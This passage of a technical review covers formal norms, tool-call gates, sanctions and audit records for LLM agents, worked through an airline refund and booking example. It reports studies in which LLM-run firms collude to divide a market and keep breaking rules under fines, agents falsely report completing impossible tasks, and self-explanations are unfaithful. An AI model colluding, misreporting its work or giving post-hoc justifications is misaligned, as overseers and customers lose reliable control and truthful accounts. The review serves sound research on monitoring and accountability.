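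A gate on tool calls also cannot control what the agent tells the customer. FORGE's airline rules block the function that issues a compensation certificate unless the customer has asked for compensation. They do not stop the agent from promising a certificate, so the agent could promise one and then be unable to issue it.

One way to extend the gate is to make sending a message a tool call. Palumbo and colleagues did this with a personal assistant divided into several agents, each dealing with different people. When a manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, Alex's private agent drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments. A rule against revealing reasons called a language model to examine the draft, and FORGE blocked it. The agent rewrote the reply using only the rejected draft and the reason for the refusal, and the new version gave only the times.

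The airline could similarly hold back any message that promises a certificate until the certificate exists. But deciding whether a message contains a promise would again require a language model, and any promise it missed would reach the customer.

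## Handling obligations, violations and sanctions between agents

A gate can stop an agent from changing a basic economy flight, but it cannot make an airline pay a refund, because when nobody sends the payment there is no call to block. The airline could have a program pay every approved refund on the seventh day, which would come close to regimentation, but transfers can still fail. A travel agency waiting for the money on a customer's behalf cannot install such a program at the airline, so it depends on sanctioning, where someone detects the late payment and imposes a consequence.

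Sanctioning has its own weaknesses. It starts only after the customer has lost money, someone has to notice the violation, and the penalty has to matter to whoever caused it. A language model has no money, so either the company that runs the agent must pay the fine, or the agent must receive the penalty as information that it takes into account.

### The life of an obligation

To know when a sanction is due, a program has to track each obligation separately. Custard, a language designed by Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, works out a norm's state from recorded events. The states, as Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, list them, are inactive, detached (in force), and satisfied or violated. N3 needs one more state, for a violation that the airline has since made good. Suppose the airline approves a refund on 3 June:

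| Date | Event | State of the duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The customer buys a ticket whose terms include N3 | Created |
| 3 June | The airline approves a refund | Active, due by the end of 10 June |
| 9 June | *Either* the airline pays | Fulfilled |
| End of 10 June | *Or* the deadline passes without payment | Violated |
| 11 June | A supervisor receives the case | Still violated |
| 14 June | The airline pays, with a voucher for the delay | Compensated |

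The escalation on 11 June fulfils a separate duty but doesn't pay the customer, so the duty to pay stays violated. N3 doesn't define what would compensate for the delay, so the airline would have to add this. "Compensated" should also remain a separate status from "fulfilled", or the airline could not count its late refunds.

### Who may release a promise

An obligation can also end when the person it is owed to waives it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand who can do this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In their simulated workplace chat, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone cancels the request. Only Alice, someone she has named or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant from its promise. Alice's manager can't do so merely by outranking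 her.

Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of the runs in which Alice herself had cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then forgot it. Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake, dropping the promise when a colleague with no authority told the assistant not to bother. Qwen3.8-27B did this in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 83%. Some of this was due to forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

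The researchers then gave five models two aids: a paragraph of English explaining who may cancel a request, and a ledger in which the agent recorded each promise, the person owed and the promise's current status (open, released, done or on hold). The table shows the share of correct runs.

| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
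| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 39% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29% | 43% | 49% | 83% |

The ledger alone nearly eliminated bookings after a valid cancellation in four of the models. But in 42% to 85% of the runs where someone without authority had spoken, the agents recorded invalid cancellations as valid, and they then acted on those entries. The ledger and the policy together did best for every model, although only GPT-6-Luna's improvement over the policy alone is clearly larger than chance would explain. An agent handling N3 therefore probably needs a record of each refund's state as well as the rule. The rule was written in ordinary English, so the experiment supports tracking obligations but does not show that the norm itself has to be formal.

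### Protocols between companies

The agency would have little reason to trust a ledger that the airline's agent keeps about the airline's own debts. Putting N3 in the airline agent's prompt doesn't help either, because the agency can't read the prompt and the airline could delete N3 from it at any time. A norm between the companies has to refer to events that both can observe, such as a request, an approval and a payment.

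Singh and Chopra have long argued for specifying interactions between agents formally, without prescribing how each agent works inside. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies this approach to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. The standard consists of data formats, prose and example messages, and leaves some assumptions unstated, including that a shopping agent waits for each reply before sending its next message. If an agent changes an order and immediately completes the purchase, the second message might arrive first, and the merchant would then sell the old order.

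Strabo uses a language called Langshaw, in which the rules of the exchange are explicit. Christie and colleagues model only checkouts, but a refund could look like this:

```
Refund
who Agency, Airline
what rid key, Paid or Refused
do
  Agency:  Request(rid, booking)
  Airline: Approved(rid, Request, amount)
  Airline: Refused(rid, Request, reason)
  Airline: Paid(rid, Approved, receipt)
sayso
  Agency:  booking
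  Airline: amount, reason, receipt
nono
  Approved Refused
```

The key `rid` connects all messages about one refund. An action that names another action can happen only after it, so the airline can't report a payment before approving it. `sayso` gives each party control over certain information, so the agency can't set the amount. `nono` prevents the same request from being both approved and refused. A software adapter works out which actions are possible at each moment and offers the agent only those. A language model could in principle choose from this list, though Christie and colleagues did not test one.

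Their shopping agent completed purchases with Google's sample merchant. It took 97 lines of code, plus 163 for a program that translates between the two systems, while Google's sample client has 915. This shows that the approach is feasible, but does not fully test conformity with the standard. The language does not let anyone change a value once it is set, so in the simpler version of the protocol an agent revises an order by cancelling it and creating another. An observer cannot tell such a revision from a real cancellation.

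The refund protocol controls the order of messages but doesn't oblige the airline to send `Paid`. If the airline approves a refund and then does nothing, the exchange is incomplete, but the airline has broken no rule of the protocol. N3 and its deadline therefore have to be added in a separate layer. Christie and colleagues mention other work by Chopra and Singh, on social norms for web-based agents, as a possible source for such a layer.

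Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, a single slide from 2026, contrasts this tradition with current agentic AI in seven pairs of phrases, including "formal, declarative" against "natural language", "flexible" against "ambiguous", and "hard guardrails" against "soft guardrails". The slide gives no argument, and the pair about guardrails is doubtful, since a company can put a hard gate around its own LLM agent, while N3 can be violated whatever notation it is written in. The contrast between "interactions" and "orchestration" is more convincing, because orchestration needs someone in charge of all the agents, and nobody is in charge of both the airline's agents and the agency's.

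### Checking negotiation messages

Sometimes the companies must also agree on terms, such as how much of a refund to pay in cash and how much in vouchers. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that checks each message between two negotiating agents before delivery and returns invalid ones to the sender. It builds on A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, which covers how messages travel but not whether an offer makes sense. Each type of negotiation has a fixed message format and a list of conditions. In bargaining, for instance, turn numbers must increase by one, two offers may not allocate more than there is, and neither agent may move the deadline.

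In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good. Splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of the maximum total value. Each figure below covers the completed negotiations out of 30 attempts, and the spread is the standard deviation in percentage points.

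| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: average value | Spread | Llama 4 Scout: average value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Fixed format, unchecked | 75.8% | 15.2 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Fixed format, checked | 78.2% | 8.3 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Checking made the results more consistent but barely changed the averages. The fixed format noticeably helped only Llama 4 Scout. It also gave the agents a turn structure that the free conversation lacked, so this gain may not come from the notation.

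The message checker could confirm that an auction bid had the right form, but not that it was honest. In the auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes it rational for everyone to bid what the item is worth to them. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, but the winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout and in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards, so the framework still needs a test on stronger ones.

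### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could profit from breaking a norm and, unlike the agents above, lose money for it. Two LLM agents each run a firm that can make products A and B. One firm makes A more cheaply and the other makes B more cheaply. In each round, the agents decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises (a Cournot market). The agents cannot talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits. Each firm can earn more by making only the product it makes more cheaply and leaving the other to its competitor, which gives buyers a single seller for each product.

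The experiment reuses the market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, so the incentive to collude can be calculated from that study's parameters. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total quantity, and each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If each firm chooses the best quantities given what the other does, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800, about $356 more.

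Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring a purely self-interested firm:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability of a sanction, S the expected loss from it, and Δπ the extra profit from collusion. A fine of 35% on $1,800 is $630, which would be enough in this example if the firm expected to pay it in about 57% of colluding rounds.

The experiment compared three regimes:

- Ungoverned: the prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit and contained no rule against collusion.
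- Constitutional: the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that someone might monitor production, but no penalty followed.
- Institutional: a public governance graph set out the possible sanctions, and software applied them.

A governance graph is a machine-readable list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. It can return to Active after a set time or several rounds of good conduct, in some cases through a state called Credited. Each norm specifies who it applies to, whether it is an obligation, prohibition or permission, the action and its object, the condition, and what happens otherwise. The central norm obliges every firm to choose its quantities independently. If the software finds evidence of collusion, the firm moves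 from Active to Warning. This "or else" clause plays a similar role to the second sentence of N3.

One program, the Oracle, searches the public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms that specialise heavily or change their output together. Another, the Controller, carries out only the moves in the graph and logs each one. Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period. Each round, every agent reads a plain-English notice about its status, its penalties, how to recover, and the other firm's status.

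GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two models. Each of these six configurations had 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90. The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe) by comparing specialisation and market concentration with the competitive benchmark.

| Result | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
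|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. With it, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

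The agents sometimes broke the rules even when they knew about the sanctions. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and 81 of the 90 governed runs included at least one of these measures. Some of the fall in profit probably comes from the fines themselves, so the fall overstates how much more competitive the market became.

### Penalties, notices and notation

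The experiment is good evidence that enforced norms reduce market division more than a prohibition alone does. It doesn't show that formal notation caused this difference, because the agents never read the formal norms, only English notices. The notices gave feedback after every round and concrete advice to "diversify across commodities", and agents lost money when they ignored the advice. Separating these effects would require further conditions, such as the same notices without fines, or the same fines imposed by ordinary code with no public graph.

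Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a few ablations (tests that change one component at a time) to choose settings such as the fines and the timing of credits, but they do not report the results. None of the ablations varied the notation. No one seems to have independently replicated the work yet.

Another problem is that the Oracle looks for specialisation and concentration, and the collusion tiers measure the same two things. If both firms halved their output of both products, prices would rise but each firm's market share would stay the same, so the run could still count as tier 0. The Oracle's other signals might catch this, but the tiers would not.

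The weak effect of the prohibition may also be specific to this setting. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable agents may treat rules in natural language as non-binding when pursuing their own goals. In the market experiment, however, the goal came from the prompt, which contained an instruction to maximise profit and, in one regime, another not to collude. Agents in that regime therefore had to weigh the two instructions against each other. An airline agent without a profit target might follow a written rule more reliably.

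The formal graph could still help people outside the market check a fine against the published rules and the log, but the experiment did not measure this.

### When the norm should change

Penalising every violation in the same way can keep a bad norm in place. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish accidental violations from four kinds of disobedience, which they define as intentional violation. Their examples include a driverless taxi that speeds to save time and one that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. Applied to N3, their scheme might look like this:

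| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A bank failure delays the payment without the airline's knowledge | Often a milder penalty, and better information |
| Direct disobedience | The airline quietly holds refunds back to earn interest | Penalty, and possibly closer monitoring |
| Justified exception | A court freezes the payment | No penalty or a smaller one; the norm stays the same |
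| Civil disobedience | The airline openly pays late to verify bank accounts, argues that the deadline is too short and accepts the penalty | Penalty, and a review of the norm |
| Trolling | The airline pays late to show that it can afford the fines | Penalty, and perhaps a review of its size |

Civil disobedience brings both a penalty and a review. In Slavkovik and colleagues' example, a social media platform treats images of female nipples as explicit content and bans users who post them. Activists post them anyway and accept the bans because they want the platform to change the rule.

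The scheme keeps the norms separate from the policy on penalties. If a court freezes a refund, the record still shows both the airline's breach of N3 and the decision to waive the penalty, so the airline can count its waivers. Slavkovik and colleagues leave the norm unchanged in such cases, but this seems too strict for LLM agents, which are unlikely to break a norm as a public protest. If the airline waives the penalty for the same reason every week, it should probably write that exception into N3.

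The classification also depends on the reasons the violator gives. Slavkovik and colleagues require that a reason be relevant and that no reliable evidence contradict it. This requirement matters for language models, which can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. A claim about a court order should count only if the airline can find the order. The scheme has no implementation or experiment, and it assumes that the institution applying it makes no mistakes.

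Slavkovik and colleagues also warn against making violations impossible just because software makes it easy. If a gate enforces N1, no agent can rebook a stranded basic economy passenger and explain why afterwards. The airline can recover some of this information from the log of blocked calls. Forty blocked attempts to rebook passengers on the day of a storm would be evidence that N1 needs an exception for cancelled flights.

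## Using formal norms to hold agents and operators to account

A log of blocked calls can help an airline improve its rules, but a customer with a complaint needs someone who is obliged to answer her and able to remedy the problem. Formal norms cannot create that obligation, but they can make the answer easier to check if the airline keeps the right records.

### Account, debate and judgment

Accountability has no settled definition. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 different definitions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations, but they start from a description that many researchers agree on. In this description, the accountee notices a bad outcome and asks the accountor for an account. In the information phase, the accountor describes what it did. In the debating phase, the accountor answers the accountee's questions and defends its conduct. In the judgment phase,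 the accountee decides whether the conduct was acceptable and what should follow.

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to be able to take either role. For the airline's agent, it makes more sense to treat the airline as the accountor towards customers, because only the airline can pay compensation or change the policy, though the agent can contribute information. Inside the airline, a manager can demand an account from the engineers or from the company that supplied the agent.

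Cranefield and Oren list four remedies: sanctions, redress (correcting the error), compensation for the harm, and measures to guarantee that the problem does not happen again. A passenger whose flight the agent changed without permission may want her old seat back and her hotel bill paid, and a sanction against an engineer would do little for her.

In Cranefield and Oren's fictional example, a delivery robot in an earthquake zone loses several hours to an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that a norm allows such requests only for missions with a priority above 5, and only if the latest map is at least a day old. Its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for earthquakes and sends a drone with the supplies.

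A formal norm would help in each phase of this exchange, up to a point. In the information phase, the robot could name the exact condition that ruled out the survey, but the formula would not prove that the map was two hours old. In the debate, the operator could re-evaluate the norm with a one-hour limit to see whether it would have permitted the survey. But the formula does not include a reason for the original one-day limit, so a person has to defend it. In the judgment phase, the formula determines whether the robot broke the norm, but not who is to blame for the delay or which remedy is fair. If the remedy is a sanction from a published list, a program can apply it consistently and log it, as the Controller did in the market experiment.

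Researchers on multi-agent systems have linked norms with accountability since at least Kibble's *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies* (2007). Chopra and Singh describe accountability in terms of how each party thinks the others ought to act. Cranefield and Oren agree that norms and commitments are important for accountability but consider them insufficient, because two parties with different knowledge and norms also need an open-ended debate.

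### What to record

Suppose a customer with an economy ticket chats with the agent on 3 March. On 20 March, she arrives for her 9 a.m. flight and learns that the agent moved her to the 11 a.m. flight. She says she never confirmed the change.

Cranefield and Oren recommend recording the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options considered and chosen with their justifications, and the results. They leave the format open. With a gate, each tool call is a decision point, so the airline could write one entry per call. This is a possible entry for the disputed change:

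| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source clause | "The customer must explicitly confirm before the agent changes a booking", policy of 2 February |
| Formal norm and version | N2, version 4 (one "yes" per list), approved by the policy manager on 5 February |
| Facts | `change`: move to the 11 a.m. flight; `confirmed_changes`: that move and one extra bag |
| Origin of the facts | `change`: the arguments of the call; `confirmed_changes`: message 13 (the list) and message 14 (the reply), as read by version 2 of the confirmation program |
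| Verdict | Allowed |
| Time | 3 March, 14:22 |
| Actor | The booking agent and its model version, acting for the customer who had logged in |

The airline needs entries for allowed calls as well as blocked ones, because this dispute is about a call that the gate let through. FORGE gives reasons for its refusals. Designers are more likely to omit the origin of each fact than any other part of an entry, because the gate doesn't need it to allow or block a call. If the entry held only `confirmed_changes`, nobody could later tell whether the customer had said "yes" or a program had misread her.

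### Replaying the verdict

If the customer takes her case to an arbitrator, the arbitrator can check the verdict without running the agent again:

1. Obtain the entry, the messages it refers to, and the norm set and evaluator in the versions used on 3 March.
2. Check that nobody has altered them since. This is possible if the airline deposited a hash of each with an outside party at the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code.
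3. Evaluate the norm set on the recorded facts. The result should be "allowed".
4. Work out the facts again from their origin, in this case by reading messages 13 and 14.
5. Remove the flight change from `confirmed_changes` and evaluate again. The result should now be "blocked", which confirms that the verdict depended on this fact.
6. Compare the gate's log with the booking system's own log, and look for changes that appear only in the second.

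Anyone who carries out step 3 correctly gets the same result. Step 4 is less certain because, if a language model originally read the customer's reply, running it again could produce a different reading. The arbitrator should therefore read the messages personally.

The arbitrator needs the complete norm set because an omitted rule could have changed the verdict. The entry should also list any evaluation errors. Cedar skips a policy that produces an error, so a replay in which the error doesn't recur could reach a different verdict.

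A matching hash shows that an entry has not changed since the airline deposited it, but the airline could have written a false entry in the first place. Emailing the customer a copy of every confirmed change would give her evidence of her own.

### Five explanations for one complaint

The customer's complaint would be the same in each of the following cases, but the arbitrator would find something different in the records.

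| Cause | Finding | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted outside the gate | The booking system shows the flight change, but the gate's log has no entry for it | The engineers responsible for sending every change through the gate |
| A fact was false | The log lists the change as confirmed, but message 14 reads "Yes, I see. What would it cost?" | Whoever built or supplied the confirmation program |
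| The translation was wrong | The customer said "yes" only to a bag, and the formal norm accepted any "yes" in the conversation | The person who approved the formal norm |
| The clause was wrong | Message 13 gave the new flight's number but not its departure time, and the policy does not require the time | The manager responsible for the policy |
| The customer is mistaken | Message 13 gives the 11 a.m. departure, message 14 reads "yes", and the replay allows the change | The customer, for the change itself; the airline still has to show her the messages |

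In the first four cases, the airline is accountable to the customer, whichever employee or supplier was at fault, and she should get her seat back or compensation. How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. For example, rewriting the policy would not help if the agent can bypass the gate.

The line between a wrong translation and a wrong clause isn't always clear. N2's English wording can be read as requiring only one "yes" per conversation. If the manager deliberately chose that reading, they are responsible for it. If a language model chose it and nobody noticed, whoever approved the formal norm without checking what a "yes" covered is at fault. To tell which happened, the arbitrator needs a record of the question the manager saw and the answer they gave.

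Even a finding that the customer is mistaken could be wrong, because the "actor" entry shows only that someone logged in with her details. If her brother was using her account, she is right that she never confirmed the change, and the dispute is then about how the airline identifies its customers.

### The same dispute with a prompt-only norm

Suppose instead that N2 appears only in the agent's prompt. If the airline has kept the trace, the arbitrator can still read the messages and the tool call, and can decide easy cases without a formal norm. A clear list followed by a clear "yes" would still count against the customer, and a call with no preceding "yes" would count against the airline.

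The other cases are harder to resolve. If message 14 reads "fine, whatever", the arbitrator cannot establish whether the model took this as a confirmation, overlooked N2 or interpreted N2 more loosely. The airline has no separate record of the facts, formula or verdict, so a false fact, a wrong reading and a missed norm look the same in the trace. The arbitrator could rerun the model on the same conversation, but the result may differ, and the airline may have replaced the model since March. The airline would still have to compensate the customer for an unauthorised change, but would not know what to fix.

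As an intermediate option, the airline could leave N2 in the prompt and evaluate a formal version on the stored traces afterwards. It would have facts, a verdict and a replay for every change in the traces, but it could not have stopped any of those changes. The verdict would show whether the agent complied with N2, but not whether having N2 in the prompt affected what the agent did.

### Asking the agent why

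The airline could also ask the agent why it changed the flight, and the agent might reply, "You confirmed the 11 a.m. departure." Such an explanation is useful evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that these explanations may not be faithful, partly because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer.

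*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a precise test. The researchers insert a factor into the input and record two values. Influence, I, is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation cites the factor and 0 if it does not. A faithful explanation has

M = I

so it mentions the factor if and only if the factor changed the decision.

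A derivation is the chain of rules and facts that leads to a verdict. Step 5 of the replay applies much the same test to the derivation. Removing the confirmation changes the verdict, and the derivation cites the confirmation. But the test can be too strict. If a customer with a basic economy ticket has not confirmed a flight change, N1 and N2 both block it. Correcting either problem alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so I is 0 for both, yet a derivation that cites both is accurate.

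The derivation explains only the gate's verdict, not why the model proposed the 11 a.m. flight. The model's own explanation may be the only direct statement available about that.

There is some evidence that such explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

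gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

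However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Mayne was also the lead author of a 2025 paper whose title includes the phrase "the unreliability of self-generated counterfactual explanations", as listed in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since an explanation can improve predictions on average and still be wrong in the case under dispute.

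Mayne and colleagues did not test agents, which also have a sequence of actions to explain. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites Barez and colleagues (2025) for the claim that an agent's stated reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact. *TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons poker-playing agents gave with their moves and with the state of the game. The reasons mostly fitted before the shared cards appeared, but contradictions and implausible justifications became much more common afterwards, when the players had more information to consider.

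Agents can also misreport what they did. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a set of tasks, some of them impossible, for example because a file was unavailable. Some agents guessed or used another source, then reported that they had completed the task as instructed. The researchers labelled 940 of 3,210 runs as misleading in this way, but this is not a natural error rate because they had collected extra runs to balance the two classes. Their method estimates the risk of a false report from the model's internal activity and, when the risk is high, prompts the agent to check its own history. This reduced misleading reports by 40.6% on average. An airline that rents its model over the internet usually cannot see this internal activity, but it can compare the agent's report with the trace.

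An agent's stated confidence is no safer to rely on than its stated reasons for acting. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One of their tools was described as resetting their internal state but did nothing. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, mainly because of the tool's description, although none of the runs succeeded. Szeider tested reports about states rather than reasons for actions, but an agent that says "I was sure you had confirmed" is also reporting a state.

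The strongest models of late 2026 may explain themselves better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models they tested. For now, the airline can use the agent's explanation to decide where to look in the trace, but should base its answer to the customer on what the trace shows.

### Objections to relying on records

Cranefield and Oren acknowledge that a log doesn't amount to an explanation, since few people could work through a complete trace. Someone has to select what matters, put it in terms the customer understands, and answer her next question. Cranefield and Oren also cite research by Fox that distinguishes access to existing information, the capacity to demand explanations, and the power to impose sanctions or compensation. Only the last makes accountability "hard". A customer who receives 40 pages of Datalog facts has only access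 to information. The airline could instead send her messages 13 and 14, a sentence about N2, and the name of a person who can reverse the change.

A more serious worry is that a formal verdict can protect the people who wrote the norm. An employee can tell the customer that the system found the change compliant, and the conversation then ends before anyone asks whether the norm was reasonable. In the earthquake example, the robot also complied, but the exchange was useful because the operator went on to question the norm. Cranefield and Oren add that a tribunal may recommend additional safety processes even when the contractor followed every regulation. Recording who approved the clause and its translation gives the customer or an arbitrator someone to question, but only if the airline lets them see more than the verdict.

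The opposite mistake is to add a norm after every complaint. Cranefield and Oren warn of growing bureaucracy, in which everyone must follow extra procedures because one person failed. If one faulty program misread a confirmation, the airline should repair that program before requiring every customer to confirm twice.

Records can also expose private data. The messages behind a single "yes" may mention an illness or a divorce, and a trace may cover several people's bookings. The airline could store the messages separately from the gate's log, restrict who can read them, and delete them earlier. But once it deletes message 14, an arbitrator can check only that the verdict followed from the recorded facts, not whether those facts were true. A confirmation button would reduce this conflict, because the record of a button press contains little private information.

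### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An airline's booking agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens the airline's job applicants could be.

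The European Commission's online text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not require a source clause, a formal norm, a verdict or a means of replaying the verdict.

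Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. Providers have the same duty under Article 19. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, also contains these related provisions:

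- Providers must give a competent authority access to the logs under their control on a reasoned request (Article 21). This provision does not extend to customers.
- A provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff (Article 17).
- EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data (Article 2).

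Six months may be too short for disputes about travel. A passenger who changes a booking in January for a flight in September could discover a problem with the change after the minimum period ends. An airline that wants to be able to answer her should keep the entry until she can no longer complain about the trip.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for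 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
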